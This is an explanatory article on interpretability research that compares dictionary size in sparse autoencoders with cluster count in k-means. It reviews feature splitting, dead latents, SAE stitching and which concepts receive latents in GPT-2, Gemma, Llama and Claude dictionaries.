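# How many features: dictionary size in sparse autoencoders and cluster count in the clustering of model activations

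## Activations, dictionaries and clusters

A neural network carries information from its input to its output in long lists of numbers. A language model, for example, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one list for each token. Researchers call such a list an activation and treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. These dimensions have no labels. Any meaning they have comes from the model's training, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work it out afterwards.

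Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and clustering algorithms both turn a large sample of activations into a list of units that a person can inspect one at a time. An SAE reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. A clustering algorithm sorts the activations into groups and describes each activation by its group. With either method, the user must choose the number of units in advance, and this choice affects which concepts get their own unit, which are split across several and which never appear.

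### Neurons and superposition

In many layers, each number in the activation is the output of one artificial neuron. Nobody would need to choose a number of units if every neuron stood for one feature, meaning one property of the input that the network itself represents, but most neurons do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes two such neurons, which are called polysemantic. One, in the vision network Inception v1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a rough idea of how common polysemantic neurons are. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2 (2019), and the explanations captured more than half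 of the variance for only 5,203 of them, though some of the failures may be due to GPT-4 rather than the neurons.

The usual explanation comes in two parts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of those directions:

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ is its strength on this input, which is zero if the feature is absent. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this hypothesis in very small networks. A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up traces of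 others. Researchers call this interference.

Sparsity makes the arrangement workable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, works through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. One feature adds 1 to the stored number and the other subtracts 1. A positive value means the first feature is present, a negative value means the second is present, and this rule fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature is independently present on 1 per cent of inputs, both are present on one input in ten thousand, and the rule recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear rule recovers half, however rare the features are.

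Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they look. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, although the network represents no more features than it has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires only on feature A and about 0.7 if it fires on A or B, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

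### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to estimate the directions. Neuroscientists decomposed natural images in this way in the 1990s, and the results resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Given many vectors $x$, the task is to find one dictionary $D$ and, for each $x$, a code $z$ with few nonzero entries such that $x \approx Dz$. Classical methods run a separate search for the best $z$ for each vector, which does not scale to modern language models, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). An SAE replaces the search with a small trained network, the encoder, that computes $z$ in one pass. Bricken and colleagues gave a second reason for preferring an SAE. Exact sparse recovery is computationally hard, and the network under study is surely not doing it, so a strong solver might find features that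 the network cannot use. Shi and colleagues report that later work repeated this argument without testing it.

For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ latents, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

The $m$ entries of $z$ are the latents' strengths, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is $d_i$, the decoder direction of latent $i$: the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it is active. The number $m$ is the dictionary size, and it is normally much larger than $n$. Training adjusts the weights to lower

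$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where $S$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Nothing in this loss mentions concepts or meaning. Bricken and colleagues applied it to 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and gave most of their attention to one with 4,096.

Versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they keep $z$ sparse.

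- The original design uses a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, together with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs, so that $k$ becomes an average and single inputs can use more or fewer latents.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which it is off, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

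Training can lower the L1 penalty by making active latents weaker, which damages the reconstruction. This side effect motivated the other three. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents' strengths and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so Bricken and colleagues fixed each direction at length 1.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) checked whether some inputs need more latents than others. Their SAE activated a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the low counts came from the token that marks the start of a text, where the activation holds little information. SAEs from 2025 that learn several nested dictionaries at once still use BatchTopK's rule for selecting latents.

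Four measures recur in the comparison of feature sets. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. A dead latent is one that does not activate on any input in a large sample. Explained variance measures how much of the activations the reconstruction returns:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than answering with the mean every time. Raw squared error would depend on the scale of the activations, and for that reason *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports explained variance instead: 0.9978, for 8,192 latents on image-patch activations of 768 numbers. Such a score shows that the activations come back nearly intact. It leaves open whether any single latent matches a feature. Cosine similarity compares two directions, usually decoder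 directions from different dictionaries:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

### K-means as a dictionary

K-means is the standard clustering algorithm. The user chooses the cluster count $K$, and the algorithm starts with $K$ points called centroids. It assigns each activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. The quantity it lowers is

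$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{x \in R_i} \|x - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is centroid $i$ and $R_i$ is its cluster. Neither step can raise this sum, so the procedure comes to rest, although a different start may lead to a different result.

K-means, like an SAE, can be written as an autoencoder, with each activation reconstructed as the centroid of its cluster. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) defines a code $z$ with $K$ entries, 1 at the nearest centroid and 0 everywhere else, and a decoder whose columns are the centroids. With this code and decoder, the SAE loss without its sparsity penalty is exactly the k-means sum. K-means is therefore a dictionary in which exactly one unit is active for each input, always at strength 1.

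A small example shows what that restriction costs. Let activations have two numbers, and let an SAE have three latents, one more than the space has dimensions. Its encoder uses the same three directions as its decoder, with a ReLU and no biases. For the activation $x = (3, 1)$ it computes:

| Latent | Decoder direction | Before ReLU | Strength | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) |
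| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (3, 1), so two active latents reconstruct the activation without error. Suppose k-means has three centroids, at (4, 1), (0, 3) and (−3, −4). Their squared distances from $x$ are 1, 13 and 61. The nearest centroid, (4, 1), becomes the reconstruction, with a squared error of 1. The activation (5, 1) is assigned to the same centroid with the same error, so the clustering doesn't distinguish it from (3, 1). The SAE does, because latent 1 has strength 5 in one case and 3 in the other. A fourth centroid would separate these two points, but separating (7, 1) as well would require a fifth. K-means needs extra clusters to capture differences in strength that an SAE can represent with a single latent.

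The SAE fails on other inputs, such as one that contains the features of latents 1 and 3 at strengths 2 and 1. The activation is then (1.4, −0.8), and the encoder turns on only latent 1, at strength 1.4, missing the feature of latent 3. This is interference again, and the dictionary avoids it only as long as the two features rarely occur together. A centroid doesn't depend on that condition. The centroid (4, 1) is the average of activations that did occur, so it mixes together everything they had in common.

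Because an SAE combines latents, it can also divide activation space into more regions than k-means can with the same number of units. Budd and colleagues show that a TopK SAE has one region for each possible set of $k$ active latents, while k-means has one per centroid. With 16,384 latents and two active at a time, there are about 134 million such sets. They also fitted both methods to 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters. The SAE had a lower error than k-means, but a higher one than k-means with a separate line of variation fitted inside each cluster. The drawback of that third method is that the numbers in its code mean something different in every cluster, whereas an SAE uses the same directions everywhere. This toy experiment illustrates their theorem but provides little evidence about which method suits the activations of a language model.

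### Four meanings of size

"The size" of a feature set can refer to four different quantities. One is the requested size, which is the dictionary size $m$ or the cluster count $K$ that the user specifies.

The number of live latents can be much smaller than the dictionary size requested. A latent that stops firing receives almost no training signal and tends to stay dead. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary for Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet in which roughly 12 million of the 34 million latents requested were live. Existing remedies only partly solve the problem. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. A 2024 method trains dead latents to fit the remaining reconstruction error, and it kept the dead share to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Without such remedies, the dead share in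 large SAEs can reach 90 per cent.

L0, the number of latents active per input, is set separately from dictionary size. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B (2024), with an average of 16, 32 or 64 latents active per input. In k-means the equivalent number is always 1, because each input is assigned to a single cluster.

Granularity is how finely the units divide what the network represents. One unit may respond to any place name and another only to Paris, and neither the requested size nor the live count is enough to tell which kind a feature set contains. The firing rates of all the latents add up to L0, so the average latent fires on a share L0$/m$ of inputs. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32, that is one input in 512. The average cluster contains one input in 512 when $K$ is 512, so a dictionary size and a cluster count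 of the same value are not comparable settings. Rarity is only a proxy for granularity. If $m$ doubles while L0 stays fixed, the average firing rate halves, which can happen because narrower latents replaced broad ones (feature splitting) or because the new latents respond to rare things that the smaller dictionary missed.

Early SAE researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write that such features would have to form a unique and complete set of atomic units, meaning units that don't break down into smaller ones. They doubt that larger SAEs will find such a set, call the choice of dictionary size subjective, and are unsure whether such units exist.

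A 2026 result from Shi and colleagues points the other way. Their method decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. On a language model with 67 million parameters, it kept roughly 6,500 to 7,000 live components while the requested number varied eightfold. The sparse dictionaries in the same comparison (transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation) had more live latents whenever the user requested more. This growth does not prove that the network lacks a definite number of features, because even in data built from exactly two features, a dictionary of 1,000 latents can score better on the SAE's own loss than the best dictionary of two. The growth is compatible both with there being a correct number of features to find and with the user only choosing a resolution.

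## What a larger dictionary adds

Researchers who trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations have found both feature splitting and latents for things the smaller ones missed. How much of each they find depends partly on their criterion for matching latents across dictionaries.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues found their main example of feature splitting in base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents has a single base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token in such a string. The dictionary of 4,096 has three, which together cover roughly the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

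One of the three latents fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. They predict similar next tokens, but the digit latent gives far less weight to another digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit. The third latent had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token for six spaces. They then decoded the strings that most activated each latent. Only those for the third latent contained readable text in ASCII, a standard character code. The split therefore reflects real differences between base64 strings, which nobody had set out to look for.

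Splitting also explains some odd latents in small dictionaries, many of which fire on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" that begins a word. Such a feature is of little use in this layer, because the language model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without it. The small dictionary had merged many "P" features, which the researchers found as separate latents in larger dictionaries. Each one fires in a different context and predicts different continuations.

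They found the "P" latents by hand. For other cases they needed a measure of how similar two latents are, and they based it on the tokens where each one fires. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two latents over a large sample of tokens, and let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the tokens on which each is active. The similarity is

$$s(a,b) = \max\big(\cos(a, b \text{ on } T_a),\ \cos(a, b \text{ on } T_b)\big)$$

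The restriction matters when one latent is much narrower than the other. Suppose a broad latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one fires at strength 1 on 10 of those. Their cosine similarity over all tokens is $10/\sqrt{100 \cdot 10}$, or about 0.32. Over the narrow latent's 10 tokens it is 1, which shows that the broad latent fires on every token where the narrow one does.

Bricken and colleagues linked latents of different dictionaries when this similarity exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph readable while still showing some detail. They started from three latents for technical text in the dictionary of 512. One fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier",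 and one for gravitation and field theory raises that of "gauge" and "Lagrangian". The larger dictionaries also have separate latents for "the" and "a", which precede slightly different sets of nouns. A larger dictionary is usually more specific than a smaller one, but it isn't simply a subdivision of it. Latents merge as well as split, since some latents in a larger dictionary are linked to several in the smaller one.

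### The "true features" conjecture

Bricken and colleagues conjectured from these observations that a dictionary of unlimited size would return the "true features", many of which would lie in tight groups with similar directions. A dictionary too small to separate the features in a group would represent them with fewer, less specific latents.

One proposed explanation for the groups is that similar features have similar effects on the model's output. A model might have several features for full stops in different contexts that all predict a space and a capital letter. The layer has to produce much the same output for all of them, so their directions end up close together.

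If the conjecture is right, the choice of dictionary size matters less than it seems to. A small dictionary would summarize a large one, so a researcher could start with a small one and turn to a larger one for detail. The conjecture also suggests that the number of features found should eventually stop growing. This is hard to check in a language model, because nobody has a list of the model's features to compare with.

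*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests the effect of dictionary size in networks where the task limits how many meaningful features there can be. The networks had 64 hidden neurons and learned three small tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd or even. The experiment varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons, and the weight of the L1 penalty from 0.01 to 10. At a weight of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing through every size tested, which the paper attributes to single features splitting into spurious pieces. At 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

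This supports the conjecture only in part. It shows that a larger dictionary need not produce more features if the penalty is strong enough. But the strength of the penalty is itself a setting, and the paper warns that absolute counts change with the SAE's configuration. On a language model, a count that levels off could mean the SAE has found all the features, or that the penalty is preventing it from finding some of them.

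Splitting may also have more to do with the method than with the network. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a broad concept being split is no evidence that the network lacks it. The pressure to split comes from the L1 penalty. Suppose the activation for a dog is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "animal" and one for "dog". A dictionary with a latent for each direction uses both at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A dictionary with a single latent along the sum uses it at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41. The same holds for cats. Training therefore favours separate latents for whole dogs and whole cats over a shared "animal" latent, even though the data contain an "animal" direction.

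Some splits are much harder to interpret than the base64 one. Shi and colleagues describe one in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. One attribute in this task, which concerns position in the sentence, has only two values, but the SAE spread it over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts. The sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers could see no common meaning in any of them.

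### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

The base64 example and the conjecture leave open how much of a larger dictionary is new. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to separate new latents from split ones. The method moves latents from one trained dictionary into another and measures the change in reconstruction error.

They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents and the same sparsity penalty, on 300 million tokens of web text each. They also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The GPT-2 dictionaries had these properties:

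| Dictionary size | L0 | Squared error | Prediction loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

The last column shows how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A value of 1 means it predicts as well as before, and 0 means it predicts as badly as with an activation of all zeros.

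The error falls at every step, but the first few steps don't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because L0 rises too. From 6,144 latents upwards, L0 stays between 42 and 44, so the fall in error from 1.63 to 1.14 comes from having more latents rather than from using more of them at once. Each doubling in that range lowers the error by roughly 5 to 11 per cent.

Stitching a small dictionary towards a larger one takes four steps.

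1. For each latent $i$ of the larger dictionary, compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction of the smaller one, and keep the highest value: $s_i = \max_j \cos(d_i^{\text{large}}, d_j^{\text{small}})$.
2. Choose a threshold $\theta$. Call latent $i$ novel if $s_i$ is below it, and a reconstruction latent if $s_i$ is above it. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.
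3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary, with their encoders and decoder directions unchanged.
4. Draw a graph with the small dictionary's latents on one side and the large dictionary's reconstruction latents on the other, and connect every pair whose similarity exceeds $\theta$. Such a two-sided graph is called bipartite. For each connected group, remove the small dictionary's latents and insert the large dictionary's.

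Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, because adding them would count the same direction twice. If an activation has strength 3 along some direction and both dictionaries have a latent for it, the combined reconstruction has strength 6 along that direction, so a reconstruction that was exact now has a squared error of 9. A novel latent has no counterpart in the smaller dictionary, so adding it should lower the error.

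An earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the full counts for the two smallest dictionaries. They took the 1,536 latents of the larger one and added them to the dictionary of 768 one at a time:

| Closest match in the smaller dictionary | Latents | Error fell | Error rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 or below (novel) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

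One of the 657 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller dictionary respond to words like "suggest" and "note" (similarity 0.35), "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and "protect" and "security" (0.30). Where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's error is 0.29 higher. Averages over all 657 latents show a similar pattern. By contrast, each dictionary has a latent for the word "with", and the directions of these two latents have a similarity of 0.99.

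Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10 per cent. The fully trained dictionary of 1,536 latents has an error about 18 per cent lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents alone give roughly half that improvement, though with more latents active per input.

Leask and colleagues repeated the two operations through four doublings, from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0 and lowered the error. Swaps lowered L0, because the larger dictionary represents the same content with fewer active latents. In this sequence, swaps also lowered the error on average, although most raised it when the researchers made them one at a time. Some connected groups contained several latents from the smaller dictionary, and some latents in the larger dictionary closely matched more than one of these. Bricken and colleagues saw similar merging in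 their technical latents. Leask and colleagues took these matches as a sign that large dictionaries also contain latents that combine several concepts, and they trained another SAE on the decoder directions to test this.

The main conclusion from stitching is that small dictionaries are incomplete. Part of their error comes from information they leave out altogether, which splitting their existing latents more finely would not supply. For example, a dictionary of 768 latents has none for "make sure". Such gaps make it hard to treat a small dictionary as a summary, which should cover everything briefly.

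The size of the missing part is much less certain, because it depends on the threshold. Bussmann and Leask say that they chose 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily", near the point where most additions go from lowering the error to raising it, so the counts in the table are not independent support for the threshold. It also fits the novel latents better than the reconstruction latents, since 96 per cent of the novel latents lower the error when added, but so do 32 per cent of the reconstruction latents. If every latent that lowers the error counted as new, there would be 909 new latents instead of 657. For Gemma they had to lower the threshold to 0.4, so the share of novel latents can't be compared between models.

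A latent can also have low similarity because it combines directions the smaller dictionary already has. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, just above the threshold. If it combines three, the cosine with each is about 0.58, and the method labels it novel even if the smaller dictionary has a latent for each direction. The insertion test partly guards against this, since adding such a latent would often duplicate what is already there and raise the error.

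Two training runs might also differ by chance, whatever their dictionary sizes. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size and found that 94 per cent of latents had a match above 0.7. Between a dictionary of 768 latents and one of 1,536, the figure was 57 per cent, so most of the difference comes from size. But the 94 per cent may not hold elsewhere. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites work in which SAEs with identical training learned different features. Where that happens, a comparison across sizes also needs a comparison across repeated runs.

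Bussmann and Leask also tried to use their result to build better dictionaries. Starting from the 768 latents, they went through the larger SAEs in order, added every latent without a close match in the collection so far, and retrained the decoder. They called the results Frankenstein SAEs. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But the method only added novel latents and didn't make the swaps that reduce L0. A Frankenstein SAE of 10,485 latents used about 110 per input, against 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Ordinary training with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have lowered the error and raised L0, so the comparison doesn't show that the Frankenstein SAE is better.

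### Decoder directions or activations

Stitching matches latents by decoder direction, while Bricken and colleagues matched them by the tokens on which they fire. Comparing decoder directions takes much less compute, since it needs only the weights of the two SAEs, and it reflects what a latent adds to the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues found that one measure explained 87 per cent of the variance in the other for pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5 in the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries. They don't report the same agreement for less similar pairs, which are usually the ones where a latent is judged to have no counterpart.

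Low cosine similarities are hard to interpret. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) calculated how high they can get by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024), the highest similarity between any two was 0.09. With four times as many directions, it was 0.10. GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions, so chance similarities are larger, but a typical random pair still has a cosine of only about 0.04. The latents nearest to "make sure" have similarities of 0.30 to 0.35, far above that, so they are related to it in some way. A latent that stitching classes as novel can therefore still be related to latents in the smaller dictionary.

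The matching rule also affects whether splitting can show up. If each latent in the large dictionary is matched to its nearest neighbour in the small one, several can share a neighbour, which looks like a split. Under a one-to-one assignment, at most one of them can be matched to that neighbour, and the rest are matched to something else or left unmatched. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* uses optimal transport, which can spread one latent's weight over several partners, and recommends comparing single latents, groups of latents and whole dictionaries side by side.

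### The same comparison on other models

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries on a different kind of activation, the single vector that an OpenAI model produces for a whole text. The texts were the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Their main SAEs had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with 16, 32 and 64 active per abstract. For each latent, they found the nearest decoder direction in a smaller dictionary.

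Some latents hardly change. One for O-type stars, which are very hot and bright, appears at all three sizes with similarities above 0.98 and never splits. A latent for periodicity in astronomical data also appears at every size, but larger dictionaries add narrower related latents, such as one for near-regular brightness changes in blazars (a type of active galaxy) that appears only in the largest dictionary. The broad periodicity latent remains alongside the narrower ones, whereas several latents replaced the single base64 latent.

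In a third case, two latents in the largest dictionary, for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models and Lyman break galaxies, both had a latent for luminous blue variable stars as their nearest neighbour. The three topics have little in common except their similar abbreviations, LTB, LBG and LBV. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the two latents are new and that the match may only reflect those abbreviations. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, so a diagram of splits will show a parent even for a latent that did not split from another.

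They also tested whether lines of descent are consistent. If latents split cleanly, matching the smallest dictionary to the largest should give the same result whether it is done directly or through the middle one. The two routes agreed completely for some latents, nearly all of which had three or fewer descendants. For the rest, the overlap ranged from none to about 60 per cent.

Part of this disorder comes from L0, which rose along with size in the three main SAEs. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the two settings separately, increasing either one made latents less similar across dictionaries. With 16 active latents at every size, more than 1,100 latents from the dictionary of 3,072 had a match above 0.95 in both larger ones, and this number fell sharply when more latents were active. Reconstruction error changed more regularly. At a fixed number of active latents, it fell as a power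 of the dictionary size, with an exponent between −0.12 and −0.18, so each doubling removes about 8 to 12 per cent of the error, close to what the larger GPT-2 dictionaries show.

Llama Scope is a set of SAEs with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents, trained on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 latents active per input at both sizes. The larger SAEs reconstructed activations better. To see what the extra latents represented, the researchers took a latent from the smaller dictionary that fires on historical events harmful to humanity and examined its nearest neighbours in both dictionaries. These covered wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events. The larger dictionary had a latent that fires only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the smaller one was for historical movements in general.

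They offer the Brexit latent as evidence that wider SAEs learn new features. But the broad latent for historical movements could equally have covered Brexit and then split. Only an insertion test like the one Leask and colleagues used would show whether the smaller dictionary lacked the information. At these sizes, whether a concept gets its own latent also depends heavily on how often it occurs in the data.

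*Med-SegLens* (2026) found the same pattern outside language. It trained SAEs on a network that outlines structures in medical images, using dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. The smallest dictionary gave broad latents that mixed features. The largest split features into fragments and had many more dead latents, and the paper chose the middle size.

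In the comments below the stitching post, a reader asked whether split latents are alternatives, of which only one applies at a time, or corners of a shared space, so that most inputs activate a mixture. Similarity scores do not settle this. Bussmann and Leask replied that one weekday latent in the dictionary of 768 becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary of 49,152, and that the weekday direction lies near the average of the individual days. The larger dictionary also contains latents that fire on several days, so at least in this family, narrow and intermediate latents exist at the same dictionary size.

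### Splitting and the network's own computation

An SAE's loss rewards any distinction that improves the reconstruction, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed the loss to find which distinctions affect the network's predictions. In their end-to-end training, the reconstruction replaces the activation and passes through the remaining layers. Training reduces the difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones, with the usual sparsity penalty but no reward for reproducing the activation itself. Because such an SAE might match the original predictions by an unusual route through the network, they also trained a version that must reproduce the activations of later layers.

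They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with a requested size of 46,080 latents. The three SAEs below damage the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

As a proxy for splitting, Braun and colleagues measured how similar each latent's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average similarity was 0.166 higher in the standard SAE than in the end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than in the version with later layers. In one region of the standard dictionary, for example, separate latents fire on "by" in "led by", "stop by", "killed by" and "posted by". The corresponding latents in the version with later layers fire on "by" or "from" in a wide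 range of contexts. The finer distinctions help to reproduce the activation but apparently have little effect on GPT-2's predictions.

End-to-end training does not make every part of the dictionary coarser. In another region, the version with later layers had 48 latents, most of them for the marker that separates documents, while the standard SAE had 2. It is also uncertain how well the similarity measure tracks splitting. Among SAEs trained by the same method, latents had closer neighbours in the dictionaries with fewer live latents, but one would expect more splitting in the larger dictionaries. Braun and colleagues suggest that the measure may depend more on sparsity or prediction quality than on the number of latents. The SAEs in the table differ in L0 by more than a factor of two, so sparsity could explain part of the gap between them.

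Purely end-to-end SAEs also learned quite different latents in two runs with different random seeds, while the standard SAEs and the version with later layers learned similar latents each time. This makes having fewer near-duplicates not much of an advantage. Dictionary size still mattered under the new loss. With all three methods, a larger requested size improved the trade-off between L0 and prediction loss until about 60 times the width of the activations, and the number of live latents kept rising with the requested size.

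## Which concepts get a latent

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training divides them unevenly, so some concepts get several latents and others get none. The allocation depends largely on how often a concept occurs in the training text. It may also depend on whether the feature is simply present or absent, or takes a continuous range of values.

### Concept frequency

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each one explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token. The share of dead latents rose steeply with size:

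| Latents requested | Dead | Live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether a dictionary covered a concept by giving Claude a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five strongest latents on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether the concept, or part of it, was the main subject of any explanation. An explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed this test, but one that described them as "especially" Feynman just passed.

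Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, which leaves about 13 of the 32 without one.

The reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The test can also miss a latent that exists, for example if it ranks sixth on the prompt or if Claude explains it badly. The reconstruction may therefore carry information about more than the 60 per cent of boroughs that have a recognisable latent of their own.

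To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data, though the count was imperfect for words like "lead" that have several meanings. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories.

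In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is slightly less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

This is roughly what one would expect if concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item has a frequency of about $c/n$ for some constant $c$. If $N$ live latents cover the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of these has a frequency of about $c/N$, which is a little below $1/N$ when $c$ is a little below 1. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law only as a speculative explanation. If their rule continues to hold, a dictionary will need about a billion live latents before a concept that occurs once in a billion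 tokens gets its own.

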